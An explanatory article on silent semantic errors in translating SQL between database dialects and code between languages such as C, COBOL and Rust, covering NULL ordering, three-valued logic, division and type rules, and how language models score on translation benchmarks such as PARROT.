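# Silent semantic errors when AI translates between formal languages and SQL dialects

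## What counts as a faithful translation?

Semantic drift is a difference in behaviour between code and a translation of it that runs and looks right. It can occur even when the translation is identical to the original, character for character. SQL is the language programs use to request data from databases. The query below asks for the two best players in a table. Ana has a score of 90 and Ben has 70. Cal has not played yet, so Cal's score is NULL, SQL's marker for missing data.

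```sql
SELECT name FROM players ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 2;
```

The database system MySQL returns Ana and Ben, while PostgreSQL returns Cal and Ana, because the two systems put missing values at opposite ends of a descending sort (see *NULL Values* in the MySQL manual and *Sorting Rows* in the PostgreSQL manual). Neither system produces an error message, and the mismatch is not a bug. When someone reported it to MySQL in 2009, the reply was that the manual documents the behaviour. But a company that moves its application from one system to the other without changing this query will publish a different list of winners.

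People encounter this problem in three tasks, which they increasingly give to large language models. The first is moving SQL between database systems, which organisations do for cost, performance or features (Emani, Wang and colleagues, 2025, in *Horizon*, a paper on a Microsoft migration tool). The second is rewriting old programs in newer languages. COBOL dates from 1959 and still runs core systems in banks and government agencies; *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) cites a 2017 Reuters figure of $3 trillion in daily commerce passing through it. People rewrite C programs for security, because memory errors are a leading cause of vulnerabilities in them, and the US government has urged a move to languages such as Rust, which prevent many of these errors (Hassnain, 2026, in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*). The third task is turning a specification, a precise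 statement of what software should do, into code.

### Text and meaning

A formal language has a syntax, which determines what text is legal, and a semantics, which determines what legal text does when run. C, COBOL, Rust and SQL are formal languages. SQL also has dialects, since each database system has its own version with its own functions, types and rules. The official SQL standard leaves many behaviours up to each system's developers, and the systems also deviate from the standard.

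An and Rigger (2026) give an example in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*. The expression `3 * 2 || '1'` is legal in MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite but has a different value in each. In MySQL, `||` means "or", so the result is true. In PostgreSQL, `||` joins text after the multiplication, so 6 and 1 become 61. SQLite also joins text, but does so before multiplying, so 2 and 1 become 21 and the result is 3 times 21, or 63. A translator that copied the expression unchanged from one of these dialects to another would pass any syntax test but change the expression's value.

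### Equivalence, and what it leaves open

The usual standard for a translation is semantic equivalence. Let S be the source, T the translation and D a set of permitted inputs. S and T are equivalent on D if

> for every x in D, the observable output of S on x equals the observable output of T on x.

A single exposing input, one on which the two outputs differ, refutes the claim. For a query, the input is the entire contents of the database, so An and Rigger's version of the definition covers every database that obeys the table's declared constraints. The definition means little until someone specifies D, what counts as observable, and how close two numbers have to be.

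The choice of D alone can determine whether a translation counts as faithful. Blain describes a COBOL tax calculation that charges 24% on incomes up to and including 191,950 and 32% above that. A Python version, which Blain wrote by hand to show the type of error, has "less than" where the COBOL has "less than or equal to". At an income of exactly 191,950, the COBOL computes a tax of 46,068 and the Python 61,424. The same error changes the result at the two lower bracket limits, 47,150 and 100,525, and nowhere else, so tests at 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000 all pass. If D excludes the three bracket limits, the programs are equivalent. Blain, who has a financial interest in the Ironproof tool, mentions zero to ten million as typical bounds for financial amounts. The income field in the example holds values up to 99,999,999.99, so a proof within those bounds would cover about a tenth of what the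 program accepts.

Hassnain compared the published output of eleven C-to-Rust translators with the original C, and also had to decide which differences to count as errors. The study excludes inputs that violate a condition given in the original's name, comments or documentation. For one translator, it tested integer functions only on arguments from 0 to 512, and its defect count leaves out six functions that went wrong only on negative or larger numbers. That is defensible, but someone planning to call those functions with negative numbers would want to know about the errors.

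The behaviour to compare depends on the kind of code. For a function, Hassnain compares the return value; for a whole program, the printed output, error messages, exit code (a number that signals success or failure) and files written; for a library, the sequence of results and of calls back into the user's code. A difference in error messages alone does not count as a defect. Researchers who verify compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, use a more abstract definition. *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) defines observable behaviour as a finite or infinite trace of the observable events in a run. For SQL, the awkward case is row order, which An and Rigger compare only when at least one of the two queries has an ORDER BY clause. None of these definitions includes running time, although a translation that runs extremely slowly would be useless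 to most people.

Comparing numbers requires a tolerance because computers store most fractions only approximately. For four of the eleven translators, Hassnain accepts floating-point results that agree to about one part in a million. This is reasonable for a numerical routine, but on a bank balance of ten million it would allow an error of ten. COBOL stores money as exact decimals, so Blain's translator produces Python with exact decimal arithmetic.

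The definition also assumes that someone knows the right output. Testers call the source of that output the oracle. In translation, unlike in most programming, the original program can usually serve as the oracle, because it can be run to see what the output should be. A specification can't be run in this way. Matching results on one set of data don't establish equivalence either, and *RISE* (2026), a study of SQL translation, counts a translation as successful only if the results match and a person then confirms that the two queries mean the same.

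### When the source permits several results

Requiring a translation to have exactly the same possible behaviours as its source is too strict when the source leaves a choice open. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) points out that C lets a compiler choose among several orders for evaluating the parts of an expression. The compiled program follows one of them, so it has fewer possible behaviours than its source, but this is not an error. The suitable requirement is refinement, which means that every behaviour of the translation must be a possible behaviour of the source, while the reverse need not hold. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) writes this in set notation as B(source) ⊇ B(translation).

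SQL allows similar freedom. Without an ORDER BY clause, the rows of a result may come in any order, and a query for "ten rows" may return any ten. PostgreSQL's *LIMIT and OFFSET*, another manual page, warns that the selection can change with the system's plan for running the query, and adds, "This is not a bug". Users still mistake it for one. In the thread *RLS creates inaccurate limit and offset results* (2025), somebody reported shifting results to the project's bug list, and the reply quoted that page. Under refinement, a translated query that returns a different ten rows is faithful. An and Rigger are deliberately stricter and count the two queries as inequivalent if their results differ, arguing that people who debug or migrate queries care about the results they actually see.

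Undefined behaviour broadens the idea further. The C standard gives no meaning to certain operations, such as reading past the end of an array, and allows any result once a program performs one. Leroy therefore requires refinement only for "safe" programs, those that can never go wrong in this way. Suppose a program divides by zero and never uses the quotient. A compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs normally even though the source had no defined behaviour. The theorem for CompCert, Leroy's C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, permits this. As *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) puts it, the compiled code may "improve" on a source that goes wrong: it must reproduce the events up to the failure, but anything may follow.

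Testers need a practical substitute for the theory. Hassnain counts a difference between the original C and its translation only if the C passes automatic detectors of undefined behaviour under two compilers and gives the same results at three levels of optimisation and with both signed and unsigned characters. This rule excludes a crash in one translated version of `uniq`, a standard utility that removes repeated lines, because the original C performs undefined arithmetic on a null pointer every time it reads input. The translation is not at fault under the definition, even though longtime users of `uniq` would find that a tool that used to work is now broken.

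Winand notes in *The implicit null ordering when null ordering is not specified* that the 2023 edition of the SQL standard lets each implementation choose where NULLs sort by default. Both lists of winners from the players query are therefore permissible under the standard, but only one matches what the company's existing database returns. An and Rigger's definition refers to queries as actual systems execute them, and Hassnain likewise treats the documented choices of real C compilers as part of the original. For migration, it seems better to judge a translation against the existing system, since downstream reports and programs depend on what that system did.

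### Loud and silent failures

A translation fails loudly when the new database rejects the query, the compiler rejects the program, or the program crashes. A silent error is a wrong result with no error message, crash or failed build. Leroy calls a compiler that silently produces wrong code "much worse" than one that crashes. The same reasoning applies to other translations, because a loud failure alerts someone who can act on it.

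The target language partly determines how many errors are silent. An and Rigger examined PARROT, a collection of SQL translations that researchers use as an answer key for grading translation systems. They took SQLite queries and their translations from PARROT, ran both on generated data, and looked at every pair whose results differed.

| Target | Pairs tested | Fail to run | Run, but results differ |
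|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | 379 | 32 | 44 |
| PostgreSQL | 488 | 139 | 29 |

PostgreSQL looks like the harder target, with 168 failures to MySQL's 76. It is also safer, because its strict type rules turn many mismatches into error messages, while MySQL converts the value and continues. Some of the 29 silent cases come from queries whose results are not fully determined, and those translations might pass a test of refinement.

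Translated programs can also run without being right. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, now an old model, translate 50 C files into Rust, with up to five rounds of error reports per run. With five runs per file, the model produced Rust that compiled for every file, but Rust that also behaved like the C on the tested inputs for only 79% of the files. The difference slightly overstates the model's errors, because the behavioural test itself nearly always failed on two of the files.

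### Rules and models

Before language models, the usual tool was the rule-based transpiler. It parses the source into a tree of the program's structure, applies rules handwritten by experts, and prints the result in the target language. Each rule gives one fixed translation. *RulER* (2025) notes, for example, that the transpiler py2many can translate Python's power operator `**` only into the C++ function `std::pow()`. That function returns an approximate floating-point number, whereas Python computes whole-number powers exactly, so large powers will come out slightly wrong wherever the operator occurs. Because the error is regular, an engineer who understands it can find every instance with a search and fix them all by changing one rule.

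Errors in Blain's own rule-based COBOL translator fit this pattern. In August 2026 an automatic proof tool refuted six of its translations, and three of the six mishandled a variable of the same name, a counter of records written. A rule-based translator can also stop without producing a translation. Blain's current version produces no Python for 400 of 2,345 test programs, either because it cannot convert a name or because the output would not compile. An earlier version printed the faulty text and counted it as a success.

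Rule-based translators take a lot of work to build, and the code they produce can be poor in style. Vendors have refined their SQL rules over many years, but the rules still do not cover everything, according to Emani and colleagues. *CrackSQL* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that where a rule is missing, the translation either fails outright or gives incorrect results, so a rule-based tool can also be silently wrong. C2Rust, a transpiler from C to Rust, reaches 95% accuracy on one benchmark, but *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) describes its output as unsafe or unidiomatic Rust, which defeats much of the purpose of leaving C.

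Language models write more natural code than rule-based translators and do not need a rule for each construct, but their errors are harder to anticipate. The same prompt can produce structurally different programs on separate runs, as *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) reports, so an error may appear in one run but not the next. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate queries from Oracle Database, it renamed columns, changed data types and added clauses that were not in the source. A function that does not exist in the target system will cause an error, but an extra clause may not. Microsoft's Horizon tool rejects any edit the model makes to parts of a query that the rule-based engine has already translated correctly.

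Fluency makes silent errors harder to spot, since the output can look plausible while violating what *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) calls essential semantic constraints. Emani and colleagues describe a mistranslation that most reviewers would approve. To find the remainder after division, IBM's Informix database has the function `MOD`, and Microsoft's SQL dialect has the operator `%`. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, swapped one for the other. But `MOD` first drops the fractional part of its argument, so for 15.7 and 10 it gives 5, while `%` gives 5.7. The models corrected the query when they were shown the mismatched outputs.

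### Should a translation keep the bugs?

Equivalence as defined above requires a translation to reproduce any mistakes in the original program. In one library, the translated Rust is correct where the original C is not, but Hassnain still counts the difference as a defect because the C is the oracle. In 12 of the study's 160 defects, the translation departs from the C but agrees with either a correction to the original or an expected result that someone had recorded.

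One reason to keep bugs in a translation is that other software may depend on them. If a payroll system has rounded the wrong way for thirty years, the systems connected to it may rely on that rounding. Keeping bugs also makes translation errors easier to detect. If a translator may depart from the original whenever the original is wrong, a difference in output no longer shows that the translation has failed, and someone has to judge each difference by hand.

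An opposing view is that what matters is whether the translation does the job the software's owner wanted done. In Leroy's more precise version, a translation may preserve the specification without preserving the behaviour. If the task is to print a prime number, a source program that prints 7 and a translation that prints 11 both succeed. Leroy notes that correctness then depends on the specification and may need proving again when the specification changes. Most old programs also lack a complete specification.

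When a two-digit COBOL field receives 105, it overflows and keeps 05 without warning, whereas Python would keep 105. Blain argues that a migration should expose such a bug instead of silently reproducing it, and Ironproof flags fields where it could occur. The translator does not have to fix the bug. A team can reproduce the 05, record it, and let the owner of the accounts, who knows what the number is for, decide on a correction as a separate change. This keeps the original program usable as an oracle for testing the translation.

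## How can one SQL query give two answers?

SQL systems largely agree on how to reason about missing values. They disagree about which operations produce a missing value and what happens to it next, and they have different rules for dividing numbers, storing dates and comparing text. If someone moves a query to a system with a different rule, the query can keep running with a different meaning. Several of the examples below use this table, called `payments`:

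| id | amount |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | NULL |
| 3 | 25 |

### Three-valued logic

The amount of payment 2 is NULL, meaning it is missing, so when SQL checks whether it is greater than 10, the result is unknown, a third truth value besides true and false. *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL*, a page on Markus Winand's reference site Modern SQL, suggests reading NULL as "could be anything". Under that reading, even `NULL = NULL` is unknown, because two missing amounts may differ.

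Conditions can combine several comparisons, so SQL needs rules for combining unknown with true and false. PostgreSQL's *Logical Operators* gives them as a truth table:

| Two conditions | Joined by AND | Joined by OR |
|---|---|---|
| both true | true | true |
| one true, one false | false | true |
| one true, one unknown | unknown | true |
| both false | false | false |
| one false, one unknown | false | unknown |
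| both unknown | unknown | unknown |

NOT unknown is also unknown. The table follows the principle that a result is unknown only if it depends on the missing value. "False AND unknown" is false because it would be false whether the unknown turned out to be true or false.

A WHERE clause, which filters rows, keeps only those for which its condition is true. This query therefore returns payments 1 and 3:

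```sql
SELECT id FROM payments WHERE amount > 10 OR amount <= 10;
```

In ordinary logic the condition is always true, but a translator who removed it as redundant would add payment 2 to the result. A CHECK constraint, which limits what a table may contain, rejects a row only if its condition is false, whereas a WHERE clause also excludes rows whose condition is unknown. The constraint `CHECK (amount <= 20)` would reject payment 3 but accept payment 2, whose amount is NULL, so moving such a rule from a table definition into a WHERE clause changes how NULLs are handled.

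Rearranging a sum can also change its result when the data contains NULLs. Modern SQL's *NULL* compares `SUM(a + b)` with `SUM(a) + SUM(b)`. Suppose a table has two rows, with a = 1 and b = 10 in the first, and a = 2 and b = NULL in the second. In the second row `a + b` is NULL, and SUM skips NULLs, so the first expression gives 11. The second expression adds 3 and 10 to get 13. All the major dialects give these two results, so the danger here comes from a translator that rearranges the formula.

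*SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* (Libkin and Peterfreund, 2020) notes that critics often blame three-valued logic for unintuitive queries and programmers' mistakes. The paper also proves that SQL could have used ordinary two-valued logic without becoming less expressive. Language models seem to have trouble with NULL too. Stanford CS145's course page *LLMs and SQL* lists NULL handling among the three most common errors in SQL written by models. That page is about turning English questions into queries, so it's only weak evidence about translation between formal languages.

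### Where NULL sorts

A comparison with NULL can return unknown, but a sort still has to put every row somewhere. The SQL standard has never settled where NULLs go. According to Winand, the 1989 edition required each system to place them either above or below all other values and let its developers choose. PostgreSQL and Oracle Database sort NULL as larger than any other value, while MySQL, SQLite and Microsoft's SQL Server sort it as smaller.

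```sql
SELECT id FROM payments ORDER BY amount DESC LIMIT 1;
```

PostgreSQL puts the payments in the order 2, 3, 1 and returns 2. MySQL puts them in the order 3, 1, 2 and returns 3, in line with MySQL's *Working with NULL Values*. Without `DESC`, the order is ascending, so PostgreSQL returns 1 and MySQL returns 2.

To get PostgreSQL's answer from MySQL, a translator can add a sort key that separates the NULLs from the rest, a technique that Modern SQL recommends because it works in all databases:

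```sql
SELECT id FROM payments
ORDER BY CASE WHEN amount IS NULL THEN 0 ELSE 1 END, amount DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The CASE expression gives payment 2 a sort key of 0 and the others a sort key of 1, so payment 2 comes first and MySQL returns 2. PostgreSQL can return MySQL's answer, 3, with a shorter fix, `ORDER BY amount DESC NULLS LAST`.

MySQL and SQL Server do not support `NULLS LAST` (Modern SQL, *order by…nulls*), so copying the phrase into either of them causes a syntax error. An easy fix is to delete it. In a descending sort, this doesn't change the result, because MySQL puts NULLs last by default, but in an ascending sort it moves them from the end to the beginning. Neither query raises an error, so a translator that learns only from error messages would not detect the changed order.

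Whoever wrote the query for PostgreSQL probably wanted the largest payment but got one with no amount. The faithful MySQL translation keeps this mistake and also returns a payment with no amount.

### Operations that disagree about NULL

Oracle Database treats a string of length zero as NULL. Oracle's *Nulls* says that this may change in a future release and advises against relying on it. PostgreSQL and MySQL treat the empty string as an ordinary value. Suppose a table of contacts holds the middle names 'Lee' (id 1), an empty string (id 2) and NULL (id 3). Three simple conditions then select these ids:

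| Condition | Oracle Database | PostgreSQL and MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| `middle_name IS NULL` | 2, 3 | 3 |
| `middle_name = ''` | none | 2 |
| `middle_name <> 'Lee'` | none | 2 |

A company that leaves Oracle Database may not notice this difference for a while. The old system has already turned every empty string into NULL, so the exported rows contain no empty strings. Queries on those rows give the same results as before, and a test of any size on the migrated data would pass. The results start to change when the application saves its first empty string in the new database.

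Joining text raises the same issue. In Oracle Database, `'a' || NULL || 'b'` is `'ab'`, because Oracle treats NULL as an empty string here. In PostgreSQL, the result is NULL. EDB's *How NULL and empty strings are treated in PostgreSQL vs Oracle*, a vendor's tutorial, shows the effect on stored rows. If a program joins first, middle and last names this way, PostgreSQL would return NULL as the full name of anyone whose middle name is NULL.

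PostgreSQL's `CONCAT` function also skips NULLs, but its result differs from Oracle Database's when every part is NULL. Oracle Database returns NULL and PostgreSQL's `CONCAT` returns an empty string, so a later `IS NULL` test gives a different answer. Writing `NULLIF(CONCAT(...), '')` restores the NULL result, because `NULLIF` returns NULL when its two arguments are equal.

A function with the same name can also behave differently in another database system. *Cracking SQL Barriers* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `CONCAT('hello', NULL)`, which returns 'hello' in PostgreSQL but NULL in MySQL.

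`GREATEST` returns the largest of its arguments. PostgreSQL and SQL Server return 25 for `GREATEST(10, NULL, 25)`, while MySQL and Oracle Database return NULL. PostgreSQL returns NULL only if every argument is NULL. In a 2007 mailing-list thread, *greatest/least semantics different between oracle and postgres*, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane called Oracle Database's behaviour "more correct", because the largest of several values is unknown if any of them is unknown, but he suspected that PostgreSQL's behaviour was "more useful".

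Since 2023, the SQL standard has required `GREATEST` and `LEAST` to return NULL if any argument is NULL. PostgreSQL had by then ignored NULL arguments in these functions for 18 years. In Modern SQL's *Greatest(), least()*, Winand argues that neither behaviour should have become standard and expects existing systems to stay as they are.

This difference can cause data loss. Suppose a company deletes accounts that have been inactive since 2020 and measures activity as `GREATEST(last_login, last_purchase)`. One customer last logged in during 2019 and never bought anything. MySQL returns NULL for this customer, so the comparison with 2020 is unknown and the company keeps the account. After a move to PostgreSQL, the same expression returns the 2019 date, and the company deletes the account.

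The effect of a unique constraint, which forbids duplicates, depends on whether two NULLs count as the same. Winand's *F292, “UNIQUE null treatment”* explains that the 2016 edition of the SQL standard treated them as different, while the 2023 edition lets each system choose its default. For a constraint on two columns, Oracle Database treats two rows as duplicates if their non-NULL parts match, so it rejects a second row containing 5 and NULL. PostgreSQL accepts that row by default. Moving data from PostgreSQL to Oracle can therefore fail with an error, while moving it the other way succeeds but then lets in duplicates that Oracle would have blocked.

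### Numbers, types and dates

Seven divided by two is 3 in PostgreSQL and 3.5000 in MySQL. PostgreSQL's *Mathematical Functions and Operators* specifies that dividing two integers drops the fraction, and SQL Server does the same. MySQL's *Arithmetic Operators* specifies that division adds four decimal places by default. For seven items in two boxes, the condition `items / boxes > 3` is therefore false in PostgreSQL and true in MySQL.

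MySQL's `DIV` operator, which drops the fraction, is the right translation of PostgreSQL's `/` for integers. `FLOOR(a / b)` gives the same results for positive numbers but can differ when one number is negative. PostgreSQL truncates towards zero, so −5 divided by 2 is −2, while `FLOOR` gives −3. Replacing every `/` with `DIV` would also be wrong, because PostgreSQL keeps the fraction when either number is a decimal. In PostgreSQL, `5.0 / 2` is 2.5, while `5.0 DIV 2` in MySQL is 2. The translator has to look up the column types, because the query text alone doesn't show which translation is correct.

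MySQL's limit on decimal places also affects longer formulas. In an example from the manual, MySQL returns 0.60288653 for `(14620 / 9432456) / (24250 / 9432456)`. The shared divisor cancels, so the exact answer is 14620 / 24250, or 0.60288660 to eight places. In PostgreSQL, both inner divisions give 0, and the query stops with an error on dividing 0 by 0.

In MySQL, dividing by zero in a SELECT produces NULL instead of an error. Suppose a report lists rows where `n / d > 1`, and `d` is 0 in one row. PostgreSQL stops the whole query with an error. In MySQL, the division gives NULL, so the condition is unknown and the query leaves out that row. A report moved from PostgreSQL to MySQL can therefore lose a row without an error. When translating from MySQL to PostgreSQL, a translator can write `n / NULLIF(d, 0)`, which Modern SQL describes as a guard against the error, and PostgreSQL will then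 leave out the row as MySQL did.

Changing a column's type can change rounding even within one system. For exact decimals, PostgreSQL rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. For floating-point numbers, the rule depends on the platform, but halves usually round to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. A migration that stores prices as floating-point numbers may produce slightly different totals from the same `ROUND` calls.

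Systems also differ in how readily they convert one type to another. Suppose a text column called `code` holds 'A12' and '0', and a query selects rows where `code = 0`. SQLite converts the number to text and returns only '0'. MySQL converts the text to numbers, turning 'A12' into 0, and returns both rows. PostgreSQL rejects the comparison of text with an integer. This strictness made it the safer target in An and Rigger's tests.

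Types with the same name may not store the same information. In Oracle Database, a DATE includes the time of day, while in PostgreSQL it stores only the calendar date. If a parcel shipped at 14:30 on 1 March 2026, the condition `shipped = DATE '2026-03-01'` is false in Oracle Database, which compares 14:30 with midnight. The condition becomes true if the migration turns the column into a PostgreSQL DATE. MySQL's DATETIME stores whole seconds unless the column definition specifies more precision, and by default it rounds to the nearest second, so a sale at 23:59:59.7 on 31 December would move into the next year's accounts.

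A model can also introduce a difference by mistranslating something that both systems support. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, translated MySQL's format code for a four-digit year into Oracle Database's code for a two-digit year. Both queries run, but the MySQL query returns 2024 and the Oracle query returns 24.

### MOD, and how models corrected it

Emani and colleagues' example of a remainder calculation has three short queries: the original for IBM's Informix, the translation for SQL Server that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all gave, and the researchers' correction. OpenAI has since replaced these three models with newer ones.

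```sql
SELECT MOD(mycol, 10) FROM mytable;           -- Informix
SELECT mycol % 10 FROM mytable;               -- first translation
SELECT CAST(mycol AS INT) % 10 FROM mytable;  -- correction
```

| mycol | Informix | First translation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15.7 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |

The first two rows contain no mismatch for the models to correct. After Emani and colleagues showed them a mismatch, the models added the CAST, which drops the fraction before SQL Server computes the remainder. Even o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length, had not added it before then. The correction depended on someone supplying a number with a fraction, such as 15.7.

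The column's type also matters. Microsoft lists integer, money and exact numeric types as valid for `%`, but not floating-point types. The first translation would fail with an error on a floating-point column, so it is silently wrong only for types such as DECIMAL.

The correction also does not work as a general rule for translating `MOD`. HCL Software's *MOD Function*, a manual page for a database descended from Informix, specifies that `MOD` drops the fraction from both arguments. `MOD(7, 2.5)` therefore gives the remainder of 7 divided by 2, which is 1. Casting only the first argument would give 2. The difference does not matter when the divisor is always 10, but a tool that learned the correction from one query and applied it to others would get some of them wrong.

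Even IBM's own databases differ here. According to the formula in IBM's *MOD*, the version in Db2 gives 5.7 for 15.7 and 10, like the mistaken translation. When the divisor is zero, most systems raise an error, but Oracle Database returns the first argument unchanged, according to SQL Tutorial's *SQL MOD*.

### Ties, letter case and the double bar

Suppose the `payments` table gains a fourth row, also with an amount of 25. A query for the single largest payment can now return row 3 or row 4, even if it sorts the NULLs correctly, because `ORDER BY amount` doesn't determine which of the two comes first. Adding `id` as a second sort key makes the result the same in every system, though it may not be the row the old system had been returning.

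Text comparison depends on a collation, a set of rules for deciding which strings are equal and how they sort. MySQL's default collation ignores case and accents, while PostgreSQL's default treats 'Ana' and 'ana' as different. If a customer registered as Ana@example.com and later types ana@example.com, the query `WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'` finds the account in MySQL but not in PostgreSQL. Applying `LOWER` to both sides restores the match but doesn't help with accents, so a search for 'jose' that found 'José' in MySQL will still miss it in PostgreSQL.

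In MySQL, the double bar means OR by default, so `'Ana' || ' ' || 'Diaz'` doesn't produce a full name. MySQL converts each string to a number, gets 0 three times, and returns 0, which means false. It records warnings about these conversions, but a program has to request them.

MySQL normally reads `||` as logical OR, but a setting called `PIPES_AS_CONCAT` makes it join text, so the meaning of a query can depend on a server's configuration. MySQL once offered an "Oracle mode" that switched on a list of settings, including this one. Sennhauser (2009), in *Bug #48034 pipe concat and concat returns NULL in sql_mode oracle*, complained that `'a' || NULL || 'b'` still gave NULL in that mode, whereas Oracle Database gives 'ab'. A developer replied that this was expected, since the mode was never meant to match Oracle Database in every case.

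Other settings have similar effects. SQL Server has one that changes how `=` treats NULL, and MySQL's *Expression Handling* notes that MySQL may truncate a number on insertion if strict mode is off. A comparison run with default settings may therefore miss a difference that occurs in production, or report one that doesn't.

### Why clean sample data hides the differences

Sample data tends to have complete rows, positive whole numbers, distinct values and consistent capitalization. Most of the examples above give matching results on such data, because each difference depends on a particular feature that sample data usually lacks, such as a NULL or a tie.

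Real data contains these ingredients, but often in only a small share of rows. If a proportion p of rows has the relevant ingredient, a random sample of n rows includes none of those rows with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one row in a thousand has it, a sample of 100 rows misses it about 90% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 rows about 37% of the time.

A sample can contain the row that causes the difference and still not reveal it. A filter such as `WHERE amount > 5` removes payment 2 before the sort, so PostgreSQL and MySQL agree. A tie matters only if it falls where LIMIT cuts off the list.

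Generated data can have the same weakness. The Horizon system puts two random rows in each table and asks a model for more only if a query returns nothing or NULL. This ensures there is some output to compare, but it also steers the data away from NULL results, where many of the differences occur.

The table definitions can rule out some differences before any test. If `amount` has a NOT NULL constraint, the column can't contain NULLs, so the sorting example gives the same answer in every database. Databases still apply the constraint differently to empty strings, which MySQL accepts and Oracle Database rejects as NULL.

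The table below shows results for default settings and covers only a small part of the subject. The main part of the SQL standard leaves 360 items to each system, according to Modern SQL.

| Construct | Results in different systems | Data that exposes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| First row after sorting `amount` in descending order | PostgreSQL, Oracle Database: a row with NULL; MySQL, SQL Server, SQLite: the largest amount | A NULL in the sort column |
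| `'' IS NULL` | Oracle Database: true; PostgreSQL, MySQL: false | An empty string |
| 'a' joined to NULL with a double bar | Oracle Database: 'a'; PostgreSQL: NULL | A NULL in one of the parts |
| `CONCAT('hello', NULL)` | PostgreSQL, Oracle Database, SQL Server: 'hello'; MySQL, Db2: NULL | A NULL argument |
| `GREATEST(10, NULL, 25)` | PostgreSQL, SQL Server: 25; MySQL, Oracle Database: NULL | A NULL argument |
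| Two rows (5, NULL) under a two-column unique constraint | PostgreSQL: accepts both; Oracle Database: rejects the second | A repeated key that is partly NULL |
| `7 / 2` | PostgreSQL, SQL Server: 3; MySQL: 3.5000 | Integers that don't divide evenly |
| `1 / 0` in a SELECT | PostgreSQL: error; MySQL: NULL | A zero divisor |
| Remainder of 15.7 divided by 10 | Informix `MOD`: 5; Db2 `MOD` and SQL Server `%`: 5.7 | A decimal with a fractional part |
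| Text column `code = 0` | SQLite: matches '0' only; MySQL: also matches 'A12'; PostgreSQL: error | Text that doesn't start with a digit |
| DATE column compared with a day | Oracle Database: compares the time too; PostgreSQL: compares only the day | A time other than midnight |
| `'Ana' = 'ana'` | MySQL: true; PostgreSQL: false | Inconsistent capital letters |
| 'a' and 'b' with a double bar between them | PostgreSQL, SQLite, Oracle Database: 'ab'; MySQL: 0 | Almost any text |
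| `LIMIT 1` with an incomplete ORDER BY | Any of the tied rows, in every system | A tie at the cut-off |

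## How well do AI systems translate SQL?

Published scores for SQL translation by language models range from below 10% to almost 100%. Some of that spread is due to differences between the models, but much of it is due to which queries the researchers chose and what they counted as correct. A single score can also report the failures without showing how many are silent.

### PARROT's two scores

*PARROT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for SQL translation, with 598 queries and their translations. ByteDance supplied 343 pairs from its move to ByteHouse, its in-house database system. Its senior SQL experts had rewritten those queries by hand. For queries from public sources, rule-based tools and a small language model drafted the translations, and people repaired drafts that didn't parse. A model generated rows of test data, and the researchers discarded pairs whose queries returned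 different results. Two larger sets, with 5,306 and 28,003 pairs, cover 22 database systems.

The first of PARROT's two scores is the share of translations that run on the target system without an error. The second is the share that return exactly the same results as the source query, down to the number of decimal places and the order of the rows. The gap between the scores consists of translations that run but return something different. Zhou and colleagues give both scores only for the ByteHouse queries:

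| Model | Runs | Results match | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of queries that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 58.6% | 54.2% | 4.4 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 56.3% | 48.7% | 7.6 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 46.9% | 40.5% | 6.4 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.9% | 32.7% | 7.3 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.2% | 22.7% | 1.5 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 21.9% | 2.0 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 21.0% | 16.9% | 4.1 | 19% |

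Most of these failures are easy to notice because the query doesn't run. A migration team would find and fix them, then put the queries that run into use. The last column, which ranges from 6% to 19%, is the relevant one for that team. o1-preview produced 193 queries that ran, and 26 of them returned different results. GPT-4o produced only 82 that ran, and 7 of them returned different results. A model that translates more queries correctly can therefore also produce more silent errors, because more of its queries run.

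The gap is only a rough measure of silent error. It includes harmless mismatches, such as an extra decimal place or unsorted rows in a different order. It leaves out wrong queries whose results happen to match on the test data.

The same mistake can also cause an error or go unnoticed, depending on the data. In one ByteHouse query, the source adds a percent sign to every rate that isn't NULL. o3-mini's translation instead adds it to every rate that isn't the empty string. The translated query failed with an error because the column held numbers. On a text column it would have run, but it would have left an empty string unchanged instead of turning it into '%'.

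Zhou and colleagues give one accuracy figure per target system for translation between better-known systems. GPT-4o's accuracy is 59% when translating into PostgreSQL and 42% when translating into SQL Server. The SQL Server percentages all correspond to a test set of 19 queries, so one query changes the score by about five points.

### An error in the answer key

PARROT's lead example translates a PostgreSQL query into MySQL and replaces `1 / col` with `1 / NULLIF(col, 0)`. This safeguard changes nothing, because the MySQL manual specifies NULL for division by zero. Yet Zhou and colleagues fault GPT-4o for omitting it, saying that MySQL would otherwise stop with an error. The safeguard belongs in translations from MySQL to PostgreSQL. The earlier CrackSQL paper, which shares several authors with PARROT, lists the same rewrite for that direction.

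The proposed answer also misses a real difference between the systems. If `col` is an integer column, the results are:

| col | PostgreSQL `1 / col` | MySQL `1 / col` | MySQL `1 / NULLIF(col, 0)` | MySQL `1 DIV col` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 0 | error | NULL | NULL | NULL |

`1 DIV col` is the best of the three translations. A grader who relied on the proposed answer would mark that translation wrong and accept a query that returns 0.5 where the original returned 0.

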